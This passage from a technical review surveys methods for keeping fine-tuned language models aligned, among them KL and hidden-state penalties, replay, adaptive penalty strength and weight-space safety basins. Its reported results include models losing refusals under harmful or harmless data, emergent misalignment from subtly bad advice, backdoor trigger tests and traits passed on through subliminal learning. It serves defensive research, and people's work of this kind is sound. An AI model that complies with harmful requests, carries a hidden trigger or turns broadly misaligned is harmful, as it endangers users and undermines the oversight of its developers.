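The mathematics result is surprising because the penalty almost eliminated the rise in attack success without using any harmful prompts. This is good evidence that keeping the model close to the reference on the new task's prompts can indirectly protect refusals. The penalty may have worked so well because matching hidden states is stricter than matching outputs.

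Replay usually means mixing stored old examples into the new training data. The version in the table, Dark Experience Replay, stores harmful prompts with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. During the update, it penalizes the squared difference between the current and stored logits. It is therefore an output penalty with a frozen reference, measured on alignment prompts. The stored set was small, with 250 prompts for the mathematics and film review tasks and 500 for code.

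Replay gave the lowest attack success of the methods in the table, but it made models refuse too much. Alssum and colleagues tested this on harmless prompts that look harmful, using models whose training data was one-tenth harmful. After mathematics training, the model refused 14.4% of these prompts with replay, 3.0% with hidden-state matching and 1.3% without a penalty. The stored set contained only harmful prompts and refusals, so adding some harmless look-alikes is an obvious remedy to try.

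These attack success rates may overstate the danger for commercially aligned models, because their alignment training is usually much more extensive. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's own aligned Llama 3.1 8B model on the same collection of mathematics problems. After five epochs without a defence, attack success rose from 1.5% to 7.6%, far below 66%. The two groups used different harmful prompts and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that light alignment is easier to lose.

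### Runs with harmful data mixed in

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service does not control what its customers upload. Alssum and colleagues therefore replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The next table gives attack success rates for different shares of harmful data.

| Training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
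| Hidden-state matching | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Hidden-state matching failed abruptly once 20% of the data were harmful, while replay continued to work. Mathematics scores stayed between 18% and 22% for both methods, so replay's advantage in safety did not come from worse task performance. Alssum and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that distillation is difficult when the student's training data differ greatly from the teacher's. A stronger penalty might have delayed the failure, because every harmful example adds to the task loss that the penalty opposes.

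The reported attack success for hidden-state matching on the three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%) is the same with 10% harmful data as with clean data. Separate training runs seldom agree this closely, so the 10% result may be unreliable and the failure could begin below 20%.

Hidden-state matching also worked less well on other models than on Llama 2, where it lowered task performance only slightly. On mathematics with Mistral, another seven-billion-parameter model, attack success was 12.5% and the task score fell from 49.8% to 36.6%. With replay, attack success was 7.1% and the score was 48.2%.

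### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Alssum and colleagues report one result for each method and task. Such comparisons can rank methods wrongly, even when the measurements contain no error. The earlier example with two weights, where aligned behaviour is nine times as sensitive to one weight as to the other, shows how. Here are two strengths for each penalty.

| Penalty | λ | New-task loss | Approximate KL (nats) |
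|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.0405 |
| L2-SP | 2 | 0.50 | 0.0125 |
| EWC | 12.3 | 0.02 | 0.0146 |
| EWC | 111 | 0.50 | 0.0045 |

At any given new-task loss, EWC has only 36% of the KL divergence of L2-SP. L2-SP at λ = 2 does preserve slightly more of the old behaviour than EWC at λ = 12.3, but that comparison is misleading because it pairs a strong L2-SP penalty with a weak EWC penalty.

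Developers can compare methods by running each at several strengths, preferably with several random seeds, and plotting drift against performance on the new task. One method is better where its curve shows less drift at the same performance. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much drift the developer will accept. Azarbal and colleagues compared methods this way in their experiment with bad medical advice.

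The best strength also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues varied the balance between a safety loss and a task loss on four tasks. A fairly wide range of settings worked for programming, but only a narrow range worked for mathematics before safety fell sharply, and some tasks' acceptable ranges barely overlapped. They computed the safety loss on example refusals rather than as a distance to a reference model. Still, EWC's uneven results suggest that penalties have the same problem, so a developer cannot safely tune β on code and reuse it for mathematics.

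Past a certain point, strengthening the penalty may add little safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that combines the task gradient with the gradient of a KL penalty on alignment examples. Giving the alignment gradient too much weight reduced task accuracy without making the model much safer. Just 20 alignment examples were enough for good safety and 94% task accuracy.

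### A comparison with tuned penalties

Xu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared several penalties in *Mask the Target*, after tuning them on the same validation data. They trained adapters for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning. They measured both learning and retention by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The two retention columns show the percentage rise in perplexity on encyclopedia articles (WikiText) and on longer English passages (LAMBADA).

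| Training | Mathematics perplexity | Rise on encyclopedia text | Rise on longer passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.21 | 0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 3.05 | 37% | 42% |
| L2-SP | 3.03 | 32% | 35% |
| EWC | 3.01 | 28% | 31% |
| Forward KL | 2.86 | 10% | 12% |
| Masked KL | 2.87 | 4% | 2% |

The output penalties preserved far more alignment than the weight-space penalties. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EWC, which normally uses old training data to estimate each weight's importance, because no method had access to that data. L2-SP could also have prevented more drift at a higher strength. Tuning makes these results more informative than arbitrary settings would, but each method still has only one data point.

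All the penalized models also learned the mathematics at least as well as the unpenalized one. The unpenalized model probably overfit, since it trained for three epochs at a fairly high learning rate. The penalty may not have seemed to hurt learning because this baseline was poor. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) found that lowering the learning rate alone usually prevents most of the loss of general ability, with similar performance on the new task. A fair test of a penalty should therefore tune the unpenalized run's learning rate too.

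The last row of the table is Xu and colleagues' own method. They point out that an ordinary KL penalty directly opposes learning. Suppose the reference gives probability 0.2 to the recorded token and 0.5 and 0.3 to two alternatives. An update raises the recorded token to 0.8 and lowers the alternatives to 0.125 and 0.075. The forward KL is 0.83 nats, even though the model has changed only in the way the data required.

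Masked KL removes the recorded token from both distributions and rescales the rest to sum to one. The other two tokens then have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 in both models, so the divergence is zero. The penalty still applies if the update changes the relative probabilities of the other tokens. Masking the recorded token only makes sense if the recorded answers are ones the developer wants the model to learn.

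They also measured how often an aligned seven-billion-parameter Qwen model refused requests after training on biomedical text. Without a penalty, its refusal rate changed by 11 to 16 points, depending on the type of adapter. With masked KL, the rate stayed within 0.8 points of the original, but the model learned slightly less: its perplexity on the new text was about 0.20 higher than without the penalty. At this size, running the reference model made training 18% slower and increased memory use by 10%.

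### Longer training

A penalty that works in a short run can be less effective in a longer one. Zhang and colleagues trained the aligned Llama 3.1 model on database code for up to 20 epochs. One of their comparison methods, Lisa, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and penalizes large changes to the weights. Attack success changed over training as follows:

| Training | Start | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
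|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Lisa | 1.5% | 14.8% | 21.2% | 32.4% |

Lisa was safer than undefended training at every point, but after 20 epochs it was less safe than undefended training had been after five. Stopping early helps but doesn't solve the problem, because much of the drift can occur before the model has finished learning the task. In one run that Elcock and colleagues followed, instruction-following had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint, of an eventual 11.8.

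In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on 25,000 to as many as 800,000 tokens of training data. They traced a curve for each objective by varying the length of training rather than the penalty strength. Attack success was similar across objectives after short runs and diverged after longer ones. The paper reports that attack success grew more slowly in models trained with a KL penalty, but that these models also learned somewhat less.

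The averages do not clearly show that the KL penalty preserves safety. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics, mean attack success over all training lengths was 11.5% with the penalty and 8.5% with plain fine-tuning. On the other three tasks, attack success was lower with the penalty, but by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error. The benefit was clearer on questionnaires that measure narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits. Plain fine-tuning raised these scores after 400,000 tokens or more, while the penalized model had no significant change at any length. The experiments used only one penalty strength, β = 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have had more effect on attack success.

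### Small models and single updates

The largest model in these experiments, a Gemma model tested by Vennemeyer and colleagues, had about nine billion parameters, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The leading commercial models are far larger and have had much longer alignment training, which could make their refusals more robust or give an update more ways to disrupt them. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that their effects may not be the same size in such models, or with full fine-tuning instead of adapters. Their attacks also used single prompts, so a model that passes these tests might still comply with harmful requests over a long conversation or misuse tools as an agent.

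All of the results come from one update to one aligned model, and Xu and colleagues leave sequences of updates to future work. It is hard to predict how far a model would drift over ten updates from the average drift of 2.29 points at the strongest penalty. If every update moved a score by that amount in the same direction, the total would be about 23 points, and if the directions were random, it would typically be about seven. A frozen reference might keep the total close to 2.29, or it might stall learning after a few updates.

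## Do the penalties hold when the new data teach bad behaviour?

On ordinary tasks, drift is a side effect of learning something useful, but when the new data contain bad answers, the task loss itself pulls the model toward behaviour the penalty is supposed to prevent. A filter could have screened for the harmful requests in the poisoned-data runs by Alssum and colleagues, but other data look far more innocent and do wider damage.

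### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on programming requests answered with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, a model might suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question about lifestyle. Azarbal and colleagues tried to contain this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they trained a model on bad medical advice.

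*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) lists several other triggers from the literature, including harmless ways of cheating on a task and unpopular aesthetic preferences. Betley and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in large models such as GPT-4o, but later researchers produced it consistently in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

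When Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on good legal advice, 0.3% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 25.3% after training on bad legal advice. But bad answers aren't the only cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public website. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

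The effect also depends on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of response length. With lengths equalized, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A defence that works on one data set may therefore fail on another that contains the same kind of bad advice.

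### A KL penalty on bad advice

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether penalties could prevent emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned an aligned seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples and low-rank adapters. The KL penalty compared the model's outputs with those of the aligned original on the same harmful training text, with a strength of β = 0.1. A second penalty, LDIFS, discouraged differences between the two models' hidden states at every fifth layer.

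To measure broad misalignment, they asked eight general questions in three formats each. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. They measured narrow misalignment the same way, on 30 held-out questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

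| Training data | Broad, no penalty | Broad, KL | Broad, hidden states | Narrow, no penalty | Narrow, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The KL penalty removed 90% to 92% of the broad misalignment in every domain. It also made the answers more coherent, so the drop doesn't come from the test ignoring garbled answers. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, broad misalignment fell from 40.8% to 5.8% after legal training and from 35.4% to 2.5% after medical training.

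Nearly all of these scores come from single runs. The paper reports the legal result at β = 0.1 twice, once as 2.21% and once as 2.96%, so small differences between methods mean little. A tenfold reduction in four domains is very unlikely to be due to chance, though eight questions are a small sample of what a model might be asked.

The penalty probably protects the model partly by making it learn less from the bad data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually increases as the model fits such data more closely, so anything that slows learning should reduce it. The medical results at different penalty strengths suggest that the penalty does more than slow learning.

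| β | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |

At β = 0.03, broad misalignment fell by about half while the model gave just as much bad medical advice. On code, a strength of 0.01 was enough to cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 1.1% without reducing the narrow behaviour. The penalty separated broad from narrow misalignment much less cleanly on legal advice, where β = 0.03 left them at 18.4% and 19.6%.

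Whether losing the narrow behaviour is a drawback depends on who is training the model. Kaczér and colleagues treat it as one because they have in mind a company that sells fine-tuning, whose customers may want unusual but fairly harmless behaviour. A developer whose data contain bad answers by accident would be glad to lose both kinds of behaviour, and could use a higher β if the rest of the task allowed it.

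The hidden-state penalty had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1. The narrow misalignment was also unchanged, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to restrain the model at all. A much stronger version might have worked, so this result does not necessarily contradict the success of hidden-state matching on harmless data in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues.

### Adding safe examples instead

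Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in safe examples amounting to 5% of the training data. They chose harmless question-and-answer pairs that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, then removed refusals. In the smaller model, this reduced broad misalignment to between 0.3% and 1.5% and left the narrow behaviour intact, but the answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty. In the larger model, broad misalignment ranged from 0.3% to 7.9% with the safe examples and from 0% to 5.8% with the KL penalty, so neither method was clearly better at preventing it.

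In another version, the aligned model wrote the answers to a random sample of harmless prompts. Training on these answers approximates a forward-KL penalty measured on prompts outside the bad data. At 5%, this version reduced broad misalignment in the smaller model to between 0.8% and 4.5%, again without reducing the narrow behaviour. These results support measuring closeness to the reference model on separate prompts when the new task requires the model to change a lot.

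Two other defences push the model toward bad behaviour during training so that the training itself shifts the weights less in that direction. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's hidden states, and the other adds an instruction to be evil to its prompt. The first reduced broad misalignment to between 0.1% and 1.8% in the smaller model, but it severely disrupted reinforcement learning. The second was much less effective in that model, leaving broad misalignment at 16.5% after legal training.

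### The cost on harmless tasks

To test how the KL penalty would affect a customer with harmless training data, Kaczér and colleagues trained the smaller model on arithmetic with redefined symbols. In the easiest version, + means multiply and × means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Two harder versions redefined more symbols. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions. With the penalty at β = 0.1, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, the same as before training.

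The form of the loss doesn't fully explain this failure. If the penalty is forward KL, averaged over tokens like the task loss, the total loss is lowest when a token in the new answer has a probability of about 91%, even if the reference gave it almost none. With reverse KL and a reference probability of one in a million, the loss is lowest at about 69%. The model trained for only one epoch, so it may not have had time to reach these probabilities. Or the code may sum the divergence over tokens but average the task loss, which would make the penalty much stronger than its weight of 0.1 suggests.

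The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model answered none correctly, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. Five further runs without the penalty averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the gain is probably real even though it comes from one penalized run. The answers are phrases copied from a passage. The model has to understand a new language, but it doesn't have to reverse predictions it already made with near certainty, as it does when the new data use + to mean multiply.

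Reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1. These are averages over three seeds, but the test had only 100 problems and the unpenalized runs varied by about three points, so the three-point difference is uncertain. With β = 1, accuracy fell below its starting level, to 61.3%.

A provider that applied β = 0.1 to every customer would therefore sometimes return a model that had learned nothing.

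### Broad and narrow solutions

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why a model trained only on bad medical advice starts to misbehave elsewhere. By Kaczér and colleagues' summary, becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned in only one domain, and the general solution is also more stable.

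L2-SP could make matters worse if the weights that confine the bad behaviour to one topic lie farther from the reference than weights that spread it everywhere. Suppose a narrow solution misbehaves only on medical questions, a broad one misbehaves everywhere, and both fit the bad medical data equally well. If the narrow solution is 1.5 times as far from the reference, L2-SP penalizes it 2.25 times as heavily, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. This steers training toward the broad solution. EWC could favour the narrow one instead if its importance values came from general prompts, where the two solutions behave differently.

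An output penalty measured on general prompts would also favour the narrow solution, because only the broad one changes the answers there. Both solutions give the same bad advice on the medical prompts, so a penalty measured on those prompts can't distinguish them directly. Yet Kaczér and colleagues measured their penalty only on the bad training text, and it still reduced broad misalignment much more than narrow misalignment. Perhaps the penalty kept the overall change small enough that answers to general questions rarely crossed the threshold for misalignment, but the experiments did not test this.

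Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate schedule, looking for runs that fitted the data at least as well as another run but had better general alignment. The differences were small and shrank as the team tested more answers, which suggests they were mostly noise. Changing the schedule doesn't seem to be enough to avoid the broad solution, at least for this model and data set.

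KL regularization can suppress the broad solution, but Kaczér and colleagues call this defence fragile, citing Soligo and colleagues' finding that the misalignment generalizes again after minimal training without the penalty. If a model is updated repeatedly, a single update on similar data without the penalty could therefore undo the protection from an earlier one.

### Adjusting the strength to the risk

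A fixed β has to suit both the harmless and the harmful examples in a data set. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead adjust it during training according to a safety signal s, which ranges from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful:

loss = (1 − β) · task loss + β · KL penalty, with β = 0.1 + 0.8 · s

As the signal s rises from 0 to 1, the weight on the penalty relative to the task loss increases from 0.11 to 9, a factor of 81. With forward KL, the optimum is again a blend of the training data and the reference, here in the proportions 1 − β and β. Suppose a harmful training answer begins with "Sure", and the reference gives that word a probability of 1%. The loss is lowest when the trained model gives it a probability of 90% if s is 0, or 11% if s is 1.

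Goel and colleagues tried two sources for the signal. One is a simple classifier that reads the reference model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. The other is a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, which reads the models' responses and rates their harmfulness from 1 to 5. The paper describes the signal in one place as computed for each batch and in another as computed once before training. Only a signal computed for each batch could react if the model's own answers became more harmful.

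In the main test, they trained five aligned models for 20 epochs on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The table gives attack success rates. Constrained SFT, an earlier method, applies a fixed constraint that is strongest on the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal usually begins.

| Model | Before training | No defence | Constrained SFT | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
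| Phi 3.5 mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

This is strong evidence that a penalty can resist openly harmful data, but weak evidence that adapting the penalty's strength helps. Every example was harmful, so an accurate signal would have stayed high throughout, and a constant β near 0.9 might have worked as well. The comparison with constrained SFT is also uneven, because that method updated all the weights while the adaptive penalty used low-rank adapters.

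A backdoor test shows the benefit of adapting the penalty more clearly. Half of the 300 training examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and the other half paired harmful requests containing a secret trigger phrase with harmful answers. Without a defence, four of the five models complied with 90% to 95% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. This fell to 21% to 46% with constrained SFT and 4% to 18% with the adaptive penalty.

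The same test shows a drawback of staying close to an imperfect reference. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model originally complied with 17.0% of these requests when they had no trigger. Undefended training reduced this rate to 3.3%, presumably because the model learned from the refusals in the data. With the adaptive penalty, the rate fell only to 12.3%.

The method worked less well when the training data contained no harmful requests. Goel and colleagues used 100 examples to teach the models that they were absolutely obedient agents. Attack success in the same Qwen model rose from 3.4% to 22.8% without a defence and to 16.0% with the adaptive penalty. This may be because the examples looked fairly safe, which kept the signal low and the penalty weak.

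Emergent misalignment could cause the same problem. The legal, medical and security data that Kaczér and colleagues used consist of innocent questions with subtly bad answers. A classifier that reads only the prompt would probably rate the questions as safe and leave β near its minimum. A language-model judge is more likely to detect the bad answers, because two other models had to classify each question-answer pair as dangerous before it was included in the data. But the judge in the adaptive method rates what the models generate, so it might detect the problem only after the trained model had started to copy the bad answers.

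Goel and colleagues report that both signals agreed closely with human ratings (rank correlation of about 0.95). In their theoretical analysis, the loss from an imperfect signal is at most a constant times the signal's average error, which is reassuring only if the errors stay small on new kinds of data. The final safety tests may also not be independent of the training. One appendix names GPT-4 as the judge for these tests, but another names gpt-oss-20b, the model that provides the training signal. If the second is correct, the models may have learned to avoid what this judge flags as harmful, in which case their scores would overstate how safe they are.

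### Traits hidden in harmless data

Sometimes neither the prompts nor the answers contain anything a judge could flag. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through training data that appear unrelated to it. Researchers might instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers then becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, even if the researchers removed every sample that mentions owls. The effect occurs reliably only when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

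In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a forward-KL penalty toward the student's original weights. They kept β at 1 for the first of three epochs, then reduced it steadily to zero. They called this liminal training and used it on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with three seeds per configuration.

When the students learned from a teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, their probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points without the penalty and 0.9 points with it. Their average accuracy in mathematics rose by almost the same amount, 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. The results varied by model. The penalty reduced the Llama model's improvement in mathematics by 7.3 points, while the Gemma model's probability of naming the animal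 still rose by 4.1 points with the penalty, compared with 13.3 without it.

These results are encouraging for traits that no filter can detect, but Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misalignment in this way, so they could not test whether the penalty would stop it. A preference for owls is also much easier to measure than a tendency to deceive.

They compared several schedules in an experiment where a different teacher solved the problems in French. The student was meant to learn the mathematics while still answering English questions in English. The French column gives the share of answers in French, averaged over all of training.

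| KL penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First epoch, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Final epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

At the start, 5.5% of the student's answers were classified as French, partly because of classifier errors, and its accuracy in mathematics was 29.3%. An early penalty therefore kept French answers near the starting level and preserved most of the learning. The average may understate how much the final-epoch penalty reduced French, because it includes two epochs without a penalty. If three-quarters of the answers had been French during those epochs and none in the last, the average would still have been 50%. The late penalty probably removed much of the French, but the student also ended with much lower accuracy.

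French answers stayed rare for two epochs after the first-epoch penalty ended, but in Soligo and colleagues' work, broad misalignment returned soon after the penalty was gone. The French result may have lasted because the student had already fitted most of the French data during the first epoch, so little pressure remained to change how it answered other questions. If broad misalignment is an easier and more stable solution than the narrow kind, further training would keep pulling the model toward it. It would be risky to let the penalty fade in alignment training because of the French result.

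## Does staying close in weights preserve a model's values?

A weight-space penalty protects alignment only to the extent that models with similar weights behave alike. Stated precisely, the claim is that every setting of the weights within some radius r of the aligned checkpoint keeps its aligned behaviour, to within a tolerance ε:

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r implies B(θ) ≥ B(θ₀) − ε

B is a score for aligned behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. For a very small r the claim is almost trivial, because a network's output probabilities change continuously with its weights. The claim matters only if r is large enough for the model to learn something new without leaving the region. If it held at that distance, weight penalties would have an advantage over output penalties, because closeness in weights would protect behaviour on every prompt, including untested ones, while output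 penalties directly protect only the prompts in their set.

### The safety basin

The best-known evidence that staying close in weights preserves a model's values comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random noise to the weights of four aligned models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each model, they drew a random direction d, rescaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and tested the model at θ₀ + αd, where θ₀ is the original weights and α ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The noise in each layer was therefore at most half as large as the weights. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase.

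Attack success stayed near its original level for some distance from the original weights, then rose abruptly. Peng, Chen and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. All four models had one, though the basins differed in width and depth. Scores on questions about mathematics, history and policy instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

To summarize a basin in one number, they defined the VISAGE score:

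VISAGE = average over α and d of (100 − attack success rate at θ₀ + αd)

Three random directions were enough for a stable average. A model that refused everything up to α = 0.4 on either side, and nothing beyond that, would score 80. The published formula also requires attack success to be below 100%. If this condition drops the points where every attack succeeds from the average, the score reflects the basin's depth more than its width.

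Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 complied with 0.2% of 520 harmful requests, and Vicuna, another seven-billion-parameter model, complied with 2.5%. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, they complied with 85.2% and 89.2%. Llama 2, which had the higher score (85.3 versus 73.3), stayed slightly safer, but this compares only two models, and both lost most of their refusals. When the training data contained 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, the attack success rate was at most 1.3%.

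Peng, Chen and colleagues plotted these runs and found that the purely harmful data moved the model out of the basin, while the mixture kept it inside. This explanation is partly circular, since the basin's edge is where refusals fail.

Bach and colleagues used VISAGE to measure the effect of harmless training. Fine-tuning on random examples from Dolly lowered the score from 78.5 to 57.0 in their Qwen model and from 67.7 to 52.8 in their Llama model. If the score measures what it should, a harmless update can leave a model with a smaller safety margin for the next update, even when the model keeps most of its refusals.

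### Certified regions

A proof can cover the whole region around a checkpoint, whereas random noise only samples it. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli provide such a proof for small control tasks. Their method, CertAlign, confines training to a region of weights in which every policy provably retains its behaviour on the original task. They tested it on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing. Of the methods they tested, only CertAlign preserved the original behaviour both provably and in practice, and it could still learn the new task to some extent.

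The same researchers explain a closely related method in more detail in *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026):

1. List every state in which some action is unsafe, such as a square next to a hole, and the safe actions available there.
2. Find the largest box around the original weights, |θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ| ≤ aᵢ, in which the policy's most probable action is provably safe in every listed state.
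3. Train on the new task, and after each step move any weight that has left the box back to its edge.

The second step runs a range of values for each weight through the network to bound its outputs. A state with m safe actions passes the check if their combined probability exceeds m/(m + 1) throughout that range. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe.

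The box is a hard limit, whereas a strong enough reward can outweigh an EWC penalty. In Frozen Lake, policies trained without constraints, with EWC and with SafeAdapt all mastered a new layout of holes. When tested again on the original layout, the unconstrained policies were safe in 10% of episodes, the EWC policies in 60% and the SafeAdapt policies in 100%, averaged over ten runs.

The guarantee covers only the property someone specified. In a second game, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. SafeAdapt's policy remained safe in every listed state of the original task, but its average reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

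Language models fall far short of the proof's conditions. The proof requires a finite list of states, a rule that labels each action as safe or unsafe, and a policy that always takes its most probable action. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible 100-token prompts. A single token is rarely safe or unsafe, and chatbots usually sample their responses. The computed limits also loosen with each layer, so the certified box may be very small in a deep network. These results show that a useful safe region can exist around a small policy, but they don't show how large it would be around a language model.

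### Random directions and training directions

The safety basin describes what happens when weights move in random directions, which is not how training moves them. Peng, Chen and colleagues note this when they explain why a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path of fine-tuning. In the earlier example of 1,000 sensitive directions out of eight billion, an update entirely along those directions could do as much damage as a random update about 2,800 times as large.

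In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of moving a model's weights the same distance in several directions. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. When they searched for the most damaging direction, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

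Training directions fell in between, depending on the data. The direction toward Qwen's own further-trained version of the model was about as harmless as random noise. Training on the Alpaca instruction data gave a narrower basin. Moving along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples quickly destroyed refusals but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. Because Chen, Wei and colleagues rescaled each update to the length of the noise, these results compare directions, not how far each kind of training would normally move the weights.

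*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that updates for a new task lined up strongly with the directions to which the old task was most sensitive, while random changes caused negligible forgetting. This fits the argument by Springer and colleagues that curvature can steer harmless training toward sensitive directions.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds in every direction, but only for a model that runs with random noise added to its weights. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the noised aligned model has a safety score of p₀, then:

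score after the update ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − ‖θ − θ₀‖/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For the Qwen model, the reported values are σ = 0.003 and a score of at least 0.9. With p₀ = 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved a distance of 0.0038. The noise has a typical length of about 250 (0.003 times the square root of seven billion), roughly 65,000 times that distance.

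Ordinary training leaves the guaranteed region immediately. At the learning rate of 0.00002 that Bach and colleagues used, the AdamW optimizer can move seven billion weights a combined distance of about 1.7 in one step, more than 400 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. The true safe radius may be larger than the guaranteed one, but the search for damaging directions suggests it is far smaller than the basin. The original claim therefore seems to hold at useful distances in most directions, but not all.

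One response is to widen the basin in advance. Chen, Wei and colleagues pretrained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model with noise in its weights, and it lost less of its earlier performance during fine-tuning. They had not aligned this model, so the experiment does not test whether a wider basin would preserve alignment.

### The location of safety behaviour

Distance is a less reliable guide because aligned behaviour depends more on some weights than on others. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei and colleagues found that a small fraction of a model's weights has a disproportionate effect on its safety. Guo and colleagues later found that one direction accounted for about half of the measured sensitivity of refusals, which is consistent with this.

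Bach and colleagues looked at the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in particular parts of a model. In the final layer, the training examples with the largest gradients tended to push these weights back toward their pretrained values more strongly than other examples. They found no such difference in the middle layers. The effect was modest, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. It appeared in the Qwen model's attention weights and the Llama model's feed-forward weights.

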